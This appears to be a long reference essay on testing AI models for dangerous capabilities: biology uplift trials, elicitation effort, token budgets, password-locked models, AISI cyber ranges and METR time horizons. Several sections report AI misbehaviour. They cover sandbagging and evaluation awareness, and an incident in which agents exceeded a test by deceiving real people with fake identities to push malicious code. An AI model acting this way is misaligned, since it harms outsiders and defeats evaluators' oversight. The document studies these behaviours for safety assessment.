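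Teaching people to make viruses also raises ethical problems. Righetti suggested using a defective or mild virus, having an expert supervise, and leaving especially dangerous steps to a trusted team working with law enforcement. Hong and colleagues chose tasks that used unrelated harmless materials, and asked an advisory board that included specialists in biosecurity and national security to authorise publication. Precautions like these make a study acceptable, but each one gives critics another reason to call it unrealistic.

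Readers of *Dangerous capability tests should be harder* on the forum LessWrong raised a different objection. One, who had learned to use a pipette as a high-school intern, thought that a lack of manual skill was a very weak defence. Many people have spent a month in a laboratory, and an attacker could recruit one of them or pay for lessons under a false pretext. If that is right, complete novices are the wrong people to study. Someone with a little training could recognise more of a model's mistakes and might gain more from it, but Hong and colleagues excluded anyone with more than two weeks' experience.

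Another question was what to conclude if both groups succeeded. The reply was that this would be bad news, but that safeguards on models would do little to reduce the risk, because people could succeed without the models. The five successes in the internet group are a mild version of this outcome, and show that a few determined beginners with a well-stocked laboratory can complete the tasks in two months using ordinary online sources. An uplift ratio of 1 would therefore not mean that the task was too hard for novices, since both groups might have succeeded.

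### Deciding without proof

Developers had to decide before any of this evidence existed. In 2024, OpenAI said its model o1-preview could not meaningfully help novices make chemical or biological weapons. Another post on Planned Obsolescence argued that the company's test results did not clearly show this. At that time, a developer with unclear results could still release a model as though it were safe.

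In May 2025 Anthropic took the opposite approach with Claude Opus 4. It applied the stricter safeguards that its policy calls AI Safety Level 3 because it could no longer rule out that the model needed them, although it had not confirmed the need. According to Zhang and colleagues, one factor was a notable uplift in Anthropic's own trials on planning how to acquire biological weapons. They also describe earlier uplift studies as extremely small (for example, 8 to 10 participants). OpenAI made a similar choice in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology without definitive evidence that it could help a novice cause severe harm.

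The laboratory trial offers a partial check on these decisions, because it used Claude Opus 4 without classifiers. Its best estimate is that the models of mid-2025 helped novices modestly. The safeguards were still reasonable, even if this estimate makes them look early, because the companies didn't have the result at the time and it doesn't rule out that the models doubled novices' performance. Filters on biology questions also impose a fairly small burden compared with the alternatives on Righetti's list, such as pausing development, so a small probability of catastrophe is enough to justify them.

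A "cannot rule out" rule stops distinguishing between models once it applies. If nobody could rule out the danger for Claude Opus 4, nobody is likely to rule it out for a stronger successor, so the rule gives no guidance on when to add the next, more expensive layer of protection. The rule is also better suited to companies that keep control of their models. According to Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the developer's first model with published weights refuses or deflects an average of 88.9% of harmful requests, but anyone who downloads a copy can train it to stop refusing. A developer that publishes weights has to judge the danger before release, because it can't add safeguards to copies that others already hold.

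The second level in OpenAI's framework, Critical, is above High and covers models that could help experts create new kinds of biological threat. Trials with novices do little to show whether a model has reached it. Zvi Mowshowitz writes on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI rated GPT-6.2 Astra, one of its newest models, High in biology and announced that it was beginning to prepare for Critical.

The evidence behind that rating was mixed. On OpenAI's own tests, the model did slightly worse than its predecessor at the High level and slightly better at the Critical level. Sequitur Research, an outside tester, found large improvements, while SecureBio found gains on some tests and losses on others. Two leading experts judged the model weak overall at devising threats.

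Mowshowitz suspects that the model recognised the tests and held back, deliberately or not. OpenAI found more signs of evaluation awareness than in the previous version. But the testers may have measured different skills, or put different amounts of effort into getting good answers. Fine-tuning the model on similar questions would help decide between these explanations, because a model that had been holding back should then improve much more than one that lacked the knowledge.

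## One model, very different scores: how much depends on the tester's effort

The same model can score very differently depending on how much effort the tester puts in. In *CyberSecEval 2*, Bhatt, Chennabasappa and colleagues at Meta (2024) measured how well models could exploit flaws in small programs written for the test. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1 on buffer overflows, one class of flaw. Bhatt and colleagues concluded from results like this that models in their present state were unlikely to disrupt hacking or defence against it. Two months later, Glazunov and Brand (2024), of Google's Project Zero security team, ran the same tests on GPT-4 Turbo with a harness called Naptime. The model scored 0.71 with one attempt per program and 1.00 with ten.

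Barnett and Thiergart, among others, describe this as a rise from 5% to 71% of flaws exploited. But the scores are averages that include half marks for partial success, so a score of 0.71 means that the model fully exploited between 42% and 71% of the programs. When Glazunov and Brand repeated Meta's procedure, the model succeeded only partially in 20 attempts per program. With Naptime, it fully exploited every program in ten attempts.

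Both set-ups used the same programs, but they differed greatly in what the model could do. Meta's prompt contained the whole program and allowed only an answer, with no reasoning. Naptime let the model reason, look through the code, run scripts, watch how the program behaved and check whether an answer worked, in up to 16 steps. One Naptime attempt is therefore more like several of Meta's attempts than one. But the model scored only 0.20 with Meta's prompt even when it gave 20 answers per program, so extra tries alone explain little of the gap.

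| Buffer overflow score | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Flash | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's prompt, 1 attempt | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Meta's prompt, 20 attempts | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Naptime, 1 attempt | 0.04 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 0.40 |
| Naptime, 10 attempts | 0.12 | 1.00 | 0.14 | 0.96 |
| Naptime, 20 attempts | 0.21 | 1.00 | 0.26 | 0.99 |

The gap was smaller on a second class of memory flaws, and part of it came from the scoring. After Glazunov and Brand removed an unintended shortcut from these programs, GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.12 with Meta's prompt and one attempt. Adding a tool that detects memory errors, so that successes registered more consistently, raised the score to 0.26, and Naptime raised it to 0.32. With 20 attempts, the model scored 0.32 with the detector alone and 0.55 with Naptime. Glazunov and Brand cautioned that such puzzles are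 far from real security research, where nobody guarantees that a flaw exists or says where to look.

### Prompts, tools and repeated attempts

A single sentence in the prompt can change a model's score substantially. Naptime's prompt, like Meta's, didn't mention that the model had to exploit a flaw. When Glazunov and Brand added a sentence saying so, Gemini 1.5 Flash's score with 20 attempts rose from 0.26 to as much as 0.72. Forbidding a model to reason also lowers its score, as Calderon and colleagues' results on factual recall showed.

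Tools help only the models that can use them. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the Naptime harness, and Glazunov and Brand think smaller models struggle to chain many tool calls together. A tester who tried it only on that model might have concluded that tools made no difference, which would have been badly wrong for its successor.

Recent measurements of what tools add on their own are scarce. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular ran long hacking tests in which AISI gave models a tool for keeping track of more of their earlier work. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, published in March 2026, acknowledges that the testers couldn't precisely separate the harness's contribution from the model's.

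The effect of repeated attempts is easier to analyse. On the second class of flaws, GPT-4 Turbo solved 32% of the programs with one attempt each. If every attempt at every program had the same independent chance of success, ten attempts should have solved 98%. The model solved 51%, and 20 attempts raised that only to 55%. It therefore had almost no chance of solving some programs, however often it tried, while it solved others easily.

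Repeated attempts also help only if the user can tell which ones succeeded. A hacker can usually see whether an attack has worked, but a novice with 20 different laboratory protocols from a model may not know which one is right.

### Scores that keep rising with the budget

The best recent evidence concerns the computing budget, which testers usually count in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). They can use it for one long attempt, which gives the model time to notice and correct its mistakes, or for several shorter ones.

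Until recently, a larger token budget rarely changed the results of hacking tests, because models got stuck early. AISI and Irregular found that models released in November 2025 could make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times as large as usual. On about 8% of AISI's tasks, models succeeded only after the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added about the same number of percentage points to the success rate. AISI gives the example of a model that scores 5% with 2 million tokens and might score 30% with 50 million. That is 4.6 doublings at about 5.4 points each. At that rate, another 25-fold increase would take the score to about 55%. The trend has to flatten before the score reaches 100%, but the first two scores aren't enough to predict where.

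Many attackers could afford a budget of 50 million tokens per run, since runs with that limit cost AISI about $10 on average and always less than $60. Testing is expensive mainly because testers have to run many tasks several times each.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by the cost per success, which is the total spent on all attempts divided by the number that succeed. As the budget grows, this cost falls at first because more attempts succeed, then rises once most of the extra tokens go to runs that have already gone wrong. The budget with the lowest cost per success indicates what an attacker who wanted the most successes for their money would spend, but a state that badly wanted to break into one particular network might spend far more.

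A limit on tokens also distorts comparisons between generations of models. AISI's later analysis, *More compute, more capability*, reports that the tokens an agent needs rise roughly in proportion to the time the task would take a skilled person. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. With a limit of 2.5 million tokens, the leading models could complete hacking tasks that take a skilled person about 2 hours, with an 80% success rate. With a limit of 50 million, they reached the same success rate on tasks that take about 14 hours.

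AISI had earlier used the smaller budget to estimate that this length doubled every 4.7 months. At that rate, a sevenfold difference equals about 13 months of progress. Newer models also gained more from the larger budget. As a result, the trend over the past year was about 60% steeper with 50 million tokens than with 2.5 million, which shortens the doubling time by more than a third. Someone projecting the small-budget trend would underestimate both what models can do now and how fast they are improving.

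Extra computing doesn't help on every test. On two software benchmarks, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance by about 25%, although AISI notes that METR's results suggest the gains may not continue on all software tasks. On HealthBench, a healthcare test, every model's score stopped rising within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computing helps most where a model can check its own work, for example by running code.

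*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that a curve may also be flat because the test prevents the model from using more compute. If a harness allows only one short answer, for example, a budget of a billion tokens changes nothing. To interpret a plateau, readers need to know what the test allowed the model to do with its tokens.

### Fine-tuning models with a known hidden ability

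Testers who fine-tune a model normally can't tell how much of its ability they have missed. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem by deliberately hiding abilities. They trained models to perform at their best when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the hidden ability without the password and compared the result with the model's performance with it.

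When the answers were long, as in writing code and solving mathematics problems, fine-tuning on a single good solution often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 solutions weren't much better than four. Multiple-choice questions took a few hundred examples, perhaps because a one-letter answer contains so little information. Training on one group of mathematics problems also restored performance on groups covering other subjects, even when each group had its own password.

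Solutions from a less capable model worked less well. When Greenblatt and colleagues used them, the locked model outperformed the weaker one but often stayed far below its own hidden ability, however many solutions they supplied. They pointed out that this weakened Anthropic's tests of Claude 3, in which the company had fine-tuned the model on demonstrations from an earlier Claude.

They also tried reinforcement learning, in which the model produces its own answers and training rewards the correct ones. In one version, they collected 640 answers, trained the model on the best 64 and repeated this 50 times. This recovered most of the model's ability to write code. It recovered much less of its ability in mathematics when the locked model was imitating one so weak that it hardly ever reached a correct solution, because there were then almost no correct answers to reward.

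Locked models can serve as the positive controls that Kaur recommends, because they give testers a known score to compare their own results with, which no other method in common use does. Suppose a locked model scores 10% without its password and 60% with it. A team that doesn't know the password but gets the model to 55% has recovered 90% of the hidden difference. A second team that uses only prompts and gets it to 20% has recovered a fifth, so a low score from that team on an ordinary model should carry much less weight than one from the first team.

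However, the result applies only to abilities hidden in a similar way. A password lock may be a simple switch that a little training can undo. The locked models had also been trained specifically in the hidden skill, which may make that skill easier to bring out than one a model picked up incidentally. In a small experiment, Greenblatt and colleagues needed two to four times as many examples to unlock models that had the lock from the beginning of their training. The password also reveals only what a prompt could bring out, so the method can't measure what new tools or lengthy training would add.

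Later studies partly confirm the original result. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which one team trained five models, two of which hid an ability, and another team tried to identify those two. One correct demonstration from the relevant test restored the full performance of both. Prompting was unreliable, and so was training on tests where the models weren't hiding anything. But *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that success with models this easy to unlock is weak evidence about more capable ones, and it presents test models that resist elicitation better.

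The greatest doubt is about abilities that people don't have. Barnett and Thiergart point out that a model might find kinds of security flaw that no human has discovered, and nobody can write demonstrations of those. In Greenblatt and colleagues' experiment, training on easier problems unlocked the ability to solve harder ones, so demonstrations at a human level might bring out skills above it. But the same kind of training had hidden the model's ability on easy and hard problems together, and nothing guarantees that a skill beyond human level is linked to ordinary ones in this way.

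The other way is reinforcement learning, which needs only a means of checking answers. It is promising for hacking if the model sometimes succeeds by chance, because a computer can verify a success. It is much less promising for biology, where checking a new idea could mean making something dangerous.

### When a model may be holding back

Low scores are harder to interpret because a model may recognise that it is being tested (evaluation awareness) or deliberately underperform (sandbagging). A model that recognises a test may still do its best.

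Developers now discuss evaluation awareness in their system cards, where they publish a model's test results. In its September 2026 card for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI acknowledges that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests reveal. According to MindStudio, a software vendor, OpenAI also concedes in the card that testers would probably not reliably catch a model that covertly underperformed.

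GPT-6.2 Astra, whose card followed in November, showed more signs of evaluation awareness. Outside testers disagreed about its hacking ability, as they had about its ability in biology. Mowshowitz reports on thezvi that AISI placed it among the best models, while Irregular found no improvement over GPT-6 Astra. He suspects that the model held back in some of AISI's work too, but the results may differ only because the two organisations used different tasks, harnesses or budgets.

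The invented example at the start of this reference shows how much the suspicion matters. On its easy test, 95% of dangerous models and 60% of harmless ones passed, and a fail lowered the probability of danger from 20% to 3%. Now suppose one dangerous model in five recognises the test and fails on purpose. Only 76% of dangerous models then pass, and a fail lowers the probability of danger only to 13%. The developer in the example would release a model only if that probability were below about 5%, so it can no longer release a model that fails the test. A pass means almost the same as before, because a model can't fake an ability it lacks.

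Taylor and colleagues found it harder to identify which models were holding back than to undo the effect. Before it was allowed to train the models, the second team classified only one of the five correctly and wrongly flagged all three that weren't holding back. With training, it got two right. Some models that weren't holding back also improved after seeing a demonstration, so improvement didn't prove that a model had been. This is a serious problem for anyone investigating whether a model underperforms on purpose, but it matters less for a capability test, because the higher score is the better estimate whatever the reason for the lower one.

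Taylor and colleagues recommend that developers routinely fine-tune models on the test's tasks. Their evidence comes from only ten models, including those in a practice round, and one team of investigators. A model that developed its own reasons for underperforming might behave differently from one with a password lock.

### An upper limit or a stated margin

Barnett and Thiergart seem right that testers have no principled way to find a model's limit. They note that scores often rise steadily when testers return to the same model, even on benchmarks without sudden jumps. A score that is still rising with the budget is only a lower bound. Even once it levels off, it shows only that a larger budget would add little with this harness and these prompts.

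A tester could instead report a score and a margin for the gains that better elicitation might bring before the next test. Open Philanthropy asked for something similar when it called for "reliable upper bounds on AI agent performance within available budgets". It also asked which improvements in prompting, tools or fine-tuning should lead developers to test a released model again. Companies build a comparable allowance into the thresholds in their frameworks through safety buffers.

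The margin for computing is the easiest to estimate, because testers can measure how the score changes with the budget. AISI is trying to forecast the results of large-budget runs from small-budget ones and to define "minimum informative budgets", beyond which a larger budget no longer helps a model solve harder tasks. The margin would still have to grow over time, because tokens get cheaper and newer models make better use of them.

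No such curve exists for a new harness. With one attempt, Naptime raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's score by 0.03 and GPT-4 Turbo's by 0.69, so a margin based on the older model would have been much too small for the newer one. A margin large enough for GPT-4 Turbo would have covered most of the scale, and a developer that applied it to every test could rarely, if ever, have concluded that a model was safe.

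Still, others can check a stated margin. Developers could keep their old models and test them again each year with the latest harnesses and larger budgets. If scores often rose by more than the stated margin, that would show the margins were too small. A good record wouldn't prove that a model had reached its limit, but for a decision about misuse, the margin only has to cover what attackers could achieve before the developer tests again and can add safeguards.

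Like Barnett and Thiergart's exception for misuse, this reasoning doesn't apply to models with published weights or to models that act against their developers' wishes. For a model with published weights, the margin would have to cover every improvement anyone might make for as long as people use it. In both cases, a low score needs support from evidence other than capability tests.

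## Tests built to last that did not: the UK AI Security Institute's simulated networks

A margin for better elicitation covers only what testers might still get out of the model they have. Its successor may do things that the current model cannot, however well testers elicit it. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tried to account for this by building hacking tests far too hard for then-current models, to track improvement in later ones. In 2026, models passed these tests much sooner than the Institute had predicted.

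Many hacking tests consist of separate puzzles, known as capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to exploit a weakness in a system and retrieve a hidden piece of data. A cyber range is a simulated network on which the model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI arranges the machines, services and weaknesses on its ranges into chains that begin where an attacker first gets access to the network. The model has to work out what is on the network, take over one machine and use what it learns there to reach the next.

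Unlike a puzzle, a range requires the model to choose between many machines, remember what it found hours earlier and notice when a line of attack is failing, so skill at puzzles doesn't guarantee success on a range. In April 2026, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 71.4% of the Institute's expert-level puzzles and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview solved 68.6%, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, but Mythos Preview did slightly better on the range that both attempted. Both differences are too small to prove much.

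A range can also record partial progress, such as whether a failed attack got through 5 steps or 25, whereas a model that fails a puzzle scores zero. But the number of steps doesn't show why the model stopped. It may have lacked a technical skill or lost track of a long plan. The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago* also raises this difficulty.

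### The Last Ones

The Institute's best-known range, The Last Ones, simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The network has about 20 machines in four sections, and a complete attack takes 32 steps, which the Institute estimates would take a person about 20 hours. Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, completed 16 steps on average. In April, the Institute reported that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts.

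A newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts in May, as Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports. It also completed Cooling Tower, a seven-step attack on an industrial control system that no model had solved by late April.

| Range | Model | Complete runs |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones | Claude Opus 4.6 | none |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (April) | 3 of 10 |
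| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (April) | 2 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 6 of 10 |
| The Last Ones | GPT-5.5 (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Cooling Tower | Claude Mythos Preview (May) | 3 of 10 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-5.6 Sol | none |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 |
| Zero Energy | GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 |

Ten attempts give only a rough estimate of a model's success rate. Three successes are consistent with a true rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%, and six with a rate from 26% to 88%. So the two versions of Mythos Preview could have been equally good, and the change in GPT-5.5's results from 2 to 3 could easily be due to chance. The overall direction is still clear, since The Decoder reports that by July GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Mythos 5 were completing nearly all of the range.

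The step count gave about two months' warning, since Opus 4.6 was completing half the steps before any model finished. But a model that completes half the steps may still be far from finishing if the later steps are harder, or it may be stuck on a single obstacle that its successor overcomes.

### Zero Energy

The Institute then built a series of harder ranges with advice from the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the British government's authority on computer security. The hardest is Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company doing sensitive commercial research. It has stronger security controls than The Last Ones and no planted route to the target, according to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026).

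The Institute spent five months building the test and predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve it, according to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*. The NCSC reviewed the design and found no complete route to the target, according to Diario TI's *GPT-6.2 Astra supera la prueba de ciberataque más difícil del Reino Unido*.

The models were told to recover the scrambled form of an administrator's password from the best-protected part of the network and given no hints. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts in November. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 11, and an unrelated technical fault cut its twelfth short. GPT-5.6 Sol, released in July, failed every time. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the two Astra models formed hypotheses, designed experiments to test them and built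 their own tools, which the Institute had not seen on earlier ranges.

The five hours reported in the headlines was the time of GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run, which cost about $50. Its median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, while GPT-6 Astra's took 42.6 hours and cost $429. The newer model's median run used 73.1 million tokens. Under the 50-million-token limit that the Institute had used in some earlier tests, at least half the runs would have failed, and the model would have looked unreliable.

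The prediction failed, but the test was not quite the one the Institute had intended, because an error in the router's settings let the models reach protected internal systems from the start, although they still had no login details. In *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, Mathur quotes the Institute's explanation that the models began from "a position of assumed compromise", as if an attacker had already got inside. Nobody yet knows whether they could have got inside without the error. The error matters less for comparing the models, since GPT-5.6 Sol failed on the range that its successors solved.

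### From never to always

A range can go from unsolvable to easy in a single generation partly because the success probabilities of its steps multiply. If a model has the same independent chance q of completing each of 32 steps, it finishes the whole chain with probability q³². It finishes about 3% of runs when q is 90%, 19% when q is 95%, and 72% when q is 99%. Reducing the failure rate at each step from 10% to 1% can therefore take a model from rarely finishing to usually finishing.

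Real attacks differ from the simple calculation because a model can retry a failed step, and it usually gets stuck because it lacks something the step requires. Under the simple calculation, a model that averages 16 steps should finish about one run in five. Opus 4.6 finished none, which weakly suggests, given how few runs there were, that some steps stopped it every time. But the change between generations is just as abrupt when a step is an obstacle of this kind, because a model that can get past it can do so on nearly every run.

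The improvement may also have been less abrupt than the results suggest. If GPT-6 Astra's true success rate on Zero Energy were 76%, it would still have about a 5% chance of succeeding in all 11 runs. If GPT-5.6 Sol had about a dozen attempts, its true rate could have been as high as 22%. A change from 22% to 76% is large, but much less abrupt than one from 0% to 100%.

These results give a rough estimate of how long such a test stays useful. On the log-odds scale of item response theory, the informative range of success rates, from about 10% to 90%, spans 4.4 units. The rise from 22% to 76% covers 2.4 units, and the two models were released about two months apart. At that pace, a series of models would cross the informative range in less than four months. On The Last Ones, successes rose from 3 to 6 in about a month, which gives a similar estimate of three and a half months.

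Both figures rest on very few runs, and the one for Zero Energy is an upper limit, because the real change may have been larger. Still, the Institute took five months to build the range. A test that takes longer to build than it stays informative has to be designed for models that don't exist yet, and the designers have to guess how good those models will be, which in this case they underestimated. GPT-5.6 Sol scored near the top of The Last Ones and at the bottom of Zero Energy, so neither range was much help in judging how capable it was or predicting how soon its successor would pass the harder one.

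Removing the planted route also made progress harder to measure. With no set list of steps, testers can't count how many a failed model completed. They can still look for milestones, such as control of a first machine, but a model may reach many of them by routes that don't lead to a solution. A developer that planned to strengthen its safeguards once a model solved Zero Energy occasionally would have found no such model among those the Institute tested.

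A set of tasks of varied difficulty avoids some of these problems. Irregular compared the same two models on FrontierCyber, a set of challenges that use real software and hardware. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the success rate rose from 14% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 63% for GPT-6 Astra on easy challenges, from 15% to 30% on medium ones and from 17% to 39% on hard ones. Neither model solved any in the hardest group, so the set can still measure improvement in the next model. However, GPT-5.6 Sol did slightly better on the "hard" challenges than on the "easy" ones, so the difficulty labels are unreliable.

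Zero Energy is still useful even though two models now always solve it, because they differ in time and cost. GPT-6.2 Astra needed little more than a third of its predecessor's time. The Institute also plans to strengthen the isolation between parts of the network and to test models from two starting positions, one outside the network and one inside. Comparing results from the two positions would show how much the router error had helped. Changing the conditions in this way is probably quicker than building a new range every few months.

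### Doubling times that kept shrinking

The Institute also tracks progress on its separate hacking tasks, where it can fit a trend. In November 2025, it estimated that the length of tasks models could complete with 80% reliability, measured by the time a skilled human would need, was doubling every 8 months. In February 2026, it revised the doubling time to 4.7 months, based on progress since reasoning models appeared in late 2024.

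The revision roughly doubles the length of tasks that models are forecast to handle a year later, from 2.8 times the current length (with a doubling time of 8 months) to 5.9 times (with a doubling time of 4.7 months). Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did significantly better than even the faster trend. Help Net Security reports that the Institute couldn't tell whether their results were an isolated jump or the start of a new trend. METR's estimate for software tasks, a doubling about every 4.2 months, is close to the February figure.

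The Institute's tasks were also becoming too easy to settle the question, so the trend was hardest to measure when a change in it mattered most. Both models succeeded almost every time on the longest tasks, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. The 80% length is the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 80%, so if the rate is still higher than that on the longest tasks, the 80% length has to be extrapolated. Removing the token limit would have made the measure unusable.

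A better estimate of the doubling time might not have predicted the result on Zero Energy. Placing a test on this scale requires knowing how long it would take a skilled person, and nobody can time a person on a route that nobody has found. The Institute could have paid human specialists to attempt the range and recorded how many succeeded and how long they took. Without such data, the prediction that the range would remain unsolved through 2026 had to rest on judgement. cursdeguvernare.ro's *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy* reports that the Institute had been raising its forecasts throughout the year and that progress was still faster than predicted.

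A result for a company's private model also gives some warning about models that anyone can download. In July, AISI found that two recent open models matched private ones released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. Peter Haigh, the NCSC's deputy chief technology officer, used a gap of 4 to 6 months to predict that abilities like those of the Astra models would reach open models during 2027. His reasoning is sensible, but AISI had warned that its comparison couldn't predict whether open models would repeat the jump made by Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5.

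### What the simulated networks leave out

Zero Energy has automated protection on its machines but no security team, human or AI, to investigate alarms and shut an intruder out. This is probably the most important omission. An attacker who experiments for 15 hours may set off many alarms, but on the range no one responds to them. Haigh cautioned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team is hard to add to a test because people are expensive to employ for dozens of runs and would learn from one run to the next.

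Several other things made the attack easier than it should have been. The Institute switched off a Windows feature that protects stored passwords, because it didn't work well inside the simulation. The software lacked the latest security updates, and the router error gave the models their head start. The Institute also disabled the models' safeguards, which is right for a test of capability but means the results don't apply to the public versions.

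But some omissions probably made the attack harder. The network was small and newly built, with no forgotten old machines and no employees to deceive. Most real companies also rely on cloud services, which could help or hinder an attacker. So nobody can turn the 100% success rate into a rate for real companies by subtracting a fixed amount. Haigh concluded that the newest models could, "perhaps likely", break into some share of British company networks without human help.

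The Institute described its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI models crack ‘hardest’ British cybersecurity test*. The results are a floor only for what the models can do on this network, where a better harness, a larger budget or human guidance might make them faster or help them solve harder versions. A model that always succeeds on the range might still fail against a defended company.

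### When agents acted outside the test

Giving a model what a human attacker would have, including internet access, makes a range more realistic. The Institute did this until July 2026, when it was comparing a new range with an existing one. Its *Incident Report* describes 122 runs across seven models, with internet access and with the developers' filters against hacking switched off. In 10 of the runs, agents took unauthorised action against real people and organisations.

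The report counts 19 such actions. Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in 9 of its 43 runs, and GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and used fake identities to press a volunteer to approve it, but the volunteer refused. The Institute's investigation found no resulting real-world harm, but in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it.

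These figures don't mean that Mythos 5 does this in a fifth of all hacking tasks, because one agent's sustained effort accounted for most of the actions. That agent also left messages and accounts online that later agents found and used, so the runs weren't independent. This is a safety problem, and it also weakens the measurement, because an agent that uses another's work isn't showing what it can do alone.

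The Institute had deliberately given the agents the internet connection so that they could download tools, so they had not broken out of their isolated machines. In some runs, an error in the instructions led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the task without going beyond the test. But agents also went beyond the test in runs where they had what they needed to solve the task as intended, so the error can't be the whole explanation. The Institute had not forbidden the agents to deceive people or use the internet in this way, because it assumed that models with safety training wouldn't need to be told. It is still unsure how far the main agent believed that the people it contacted were part of a fictional exercise.

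On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, the Institute's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the system. Within about an hour, they had stopped all related tests and isolated the machines. The Institute also disabled its staff's access to the most capable models. It then redesigned its procedures so that containment no longer depends on the model following the rules. Testers now have to justify internet access for each test, live monitoring can block actions, and additional checks confirm that the intended solution works.

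These changes limit what a test can measure. Zero Energy ran with separate monitoring and no internet access, so the models couldn't look up a recently published weakness or download a tool they lacked. Successes under these limits are just as convincing, since a model that succeeds with fewer resources could presumably succeed with more. GPT-5.6 Sol's failure is harder to interpret, because a real attacker would give it internet access and it might then have succeeded. Safety restrictions therefore weaken the evidence mainly when a model fails, which is when a developer would most like to rely on the result.

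Testers can recover some of the lost realism by putting copies of common tools and reference works inside the closed network. They can also simulate the outside world. In September, AISI reported a test in which GPT-6 Astra carried out unauthorised attacks on simulated software suppliers more often than earlier OpenAI models had. The test measures propensity as well as capability and puts no real person at risk. But an agent may be able to tell that it is in a simulation. In an experiment that AISI reported in April, an agent in an isolated system worked out which organisation was running it, despite precautions.

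## METR's time horizon: a measure made for extrapolation

A simulated network has a single level of difficulty, so it stops being informative soon after the first model completes it. METR, a research non-profit, instead uses many tasks, which take a person anywhere from seconds to more than a day, and estimates how long a task each model can handle. This estimate, in minutes or hours, has no upper limit, so anyone can plot it against models' release dates and extend the line.

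METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task it can complete on its own half the time, measured by how long the task takes human professionals. METR explains on its results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that the hours measure how hard the task is, though readers often mistake them for the time a model can work unattended. Models that succeed at a task are usually several times faster than people.

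### From working times to a curve

METR's tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check whether an attempt succeeded. To measure a task's length, METR pays skilled professionals, who average about five years' experience, to do it as quickly as they can. The length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so successes in one hour and four hours give a length of two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical re-analysis of METR's data, reports that a typical task gets about four human attempts. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid times, for example because too few people succeeded, and used an expert's value instead.

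METR then runs each model about six times on every task and fits a curve to the results:

log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log₂ t

Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person t minutes, α is higher for more capable models, and β is how much each doubling of task length lowers the log-odds of success. The formula comes from item response theory, but it uses the logarithm of human time as the measure of difficulty instead of estimating difficulty from models' answers. The 50% horizon is the task length at which p is one half. Related tasks count for less in the fit because a model that can do one can often do the others. For example, nine tasks from the same family together count as much as three unrelated tasks.

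On METR's original tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 had a horizon of 289 minutes at 50% success but only 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. These two values determine the whole curve. Going from 27 minutes to 289 takes 3.42 doublings, over which the odds of success fall from 4:1 to 1:1, so each doubling cuts the odds by a third. A 16-hour task, more than three times as long as the 50% horizon, is another 1.73 doublings, which lowers the odds to about 1:2, or about a one-in-three chance of success.

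This estimate depends on the shape of the curve. If a model were instead equally likely to make a fatal mistake in every minute's worth of human work, its success rate would halve with every additional 289 minutes. It would have only a 10% chance of completing a 16-hour task, but its 80% horizon would be 93 minutes, far longer than the 27 minutes that METR measured.

METR's flatter curve could mean that a model becomes less likely to fail as it gets further into a task, or simply that some long tasks are easy for models and some short ones hard. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026), another re-analysis of METR's runs, argues that success curves alone can't show how the risk of failure changes within a task. Repeated runs of the same task can, but only under assumptions that the data don't verify. The logistic curve is a convenient summary and doesn't describe how a model's reasoning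 breaks down. *Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) makes this point about similar horizons for mathematical puzzles.

### How fast the horizon grows

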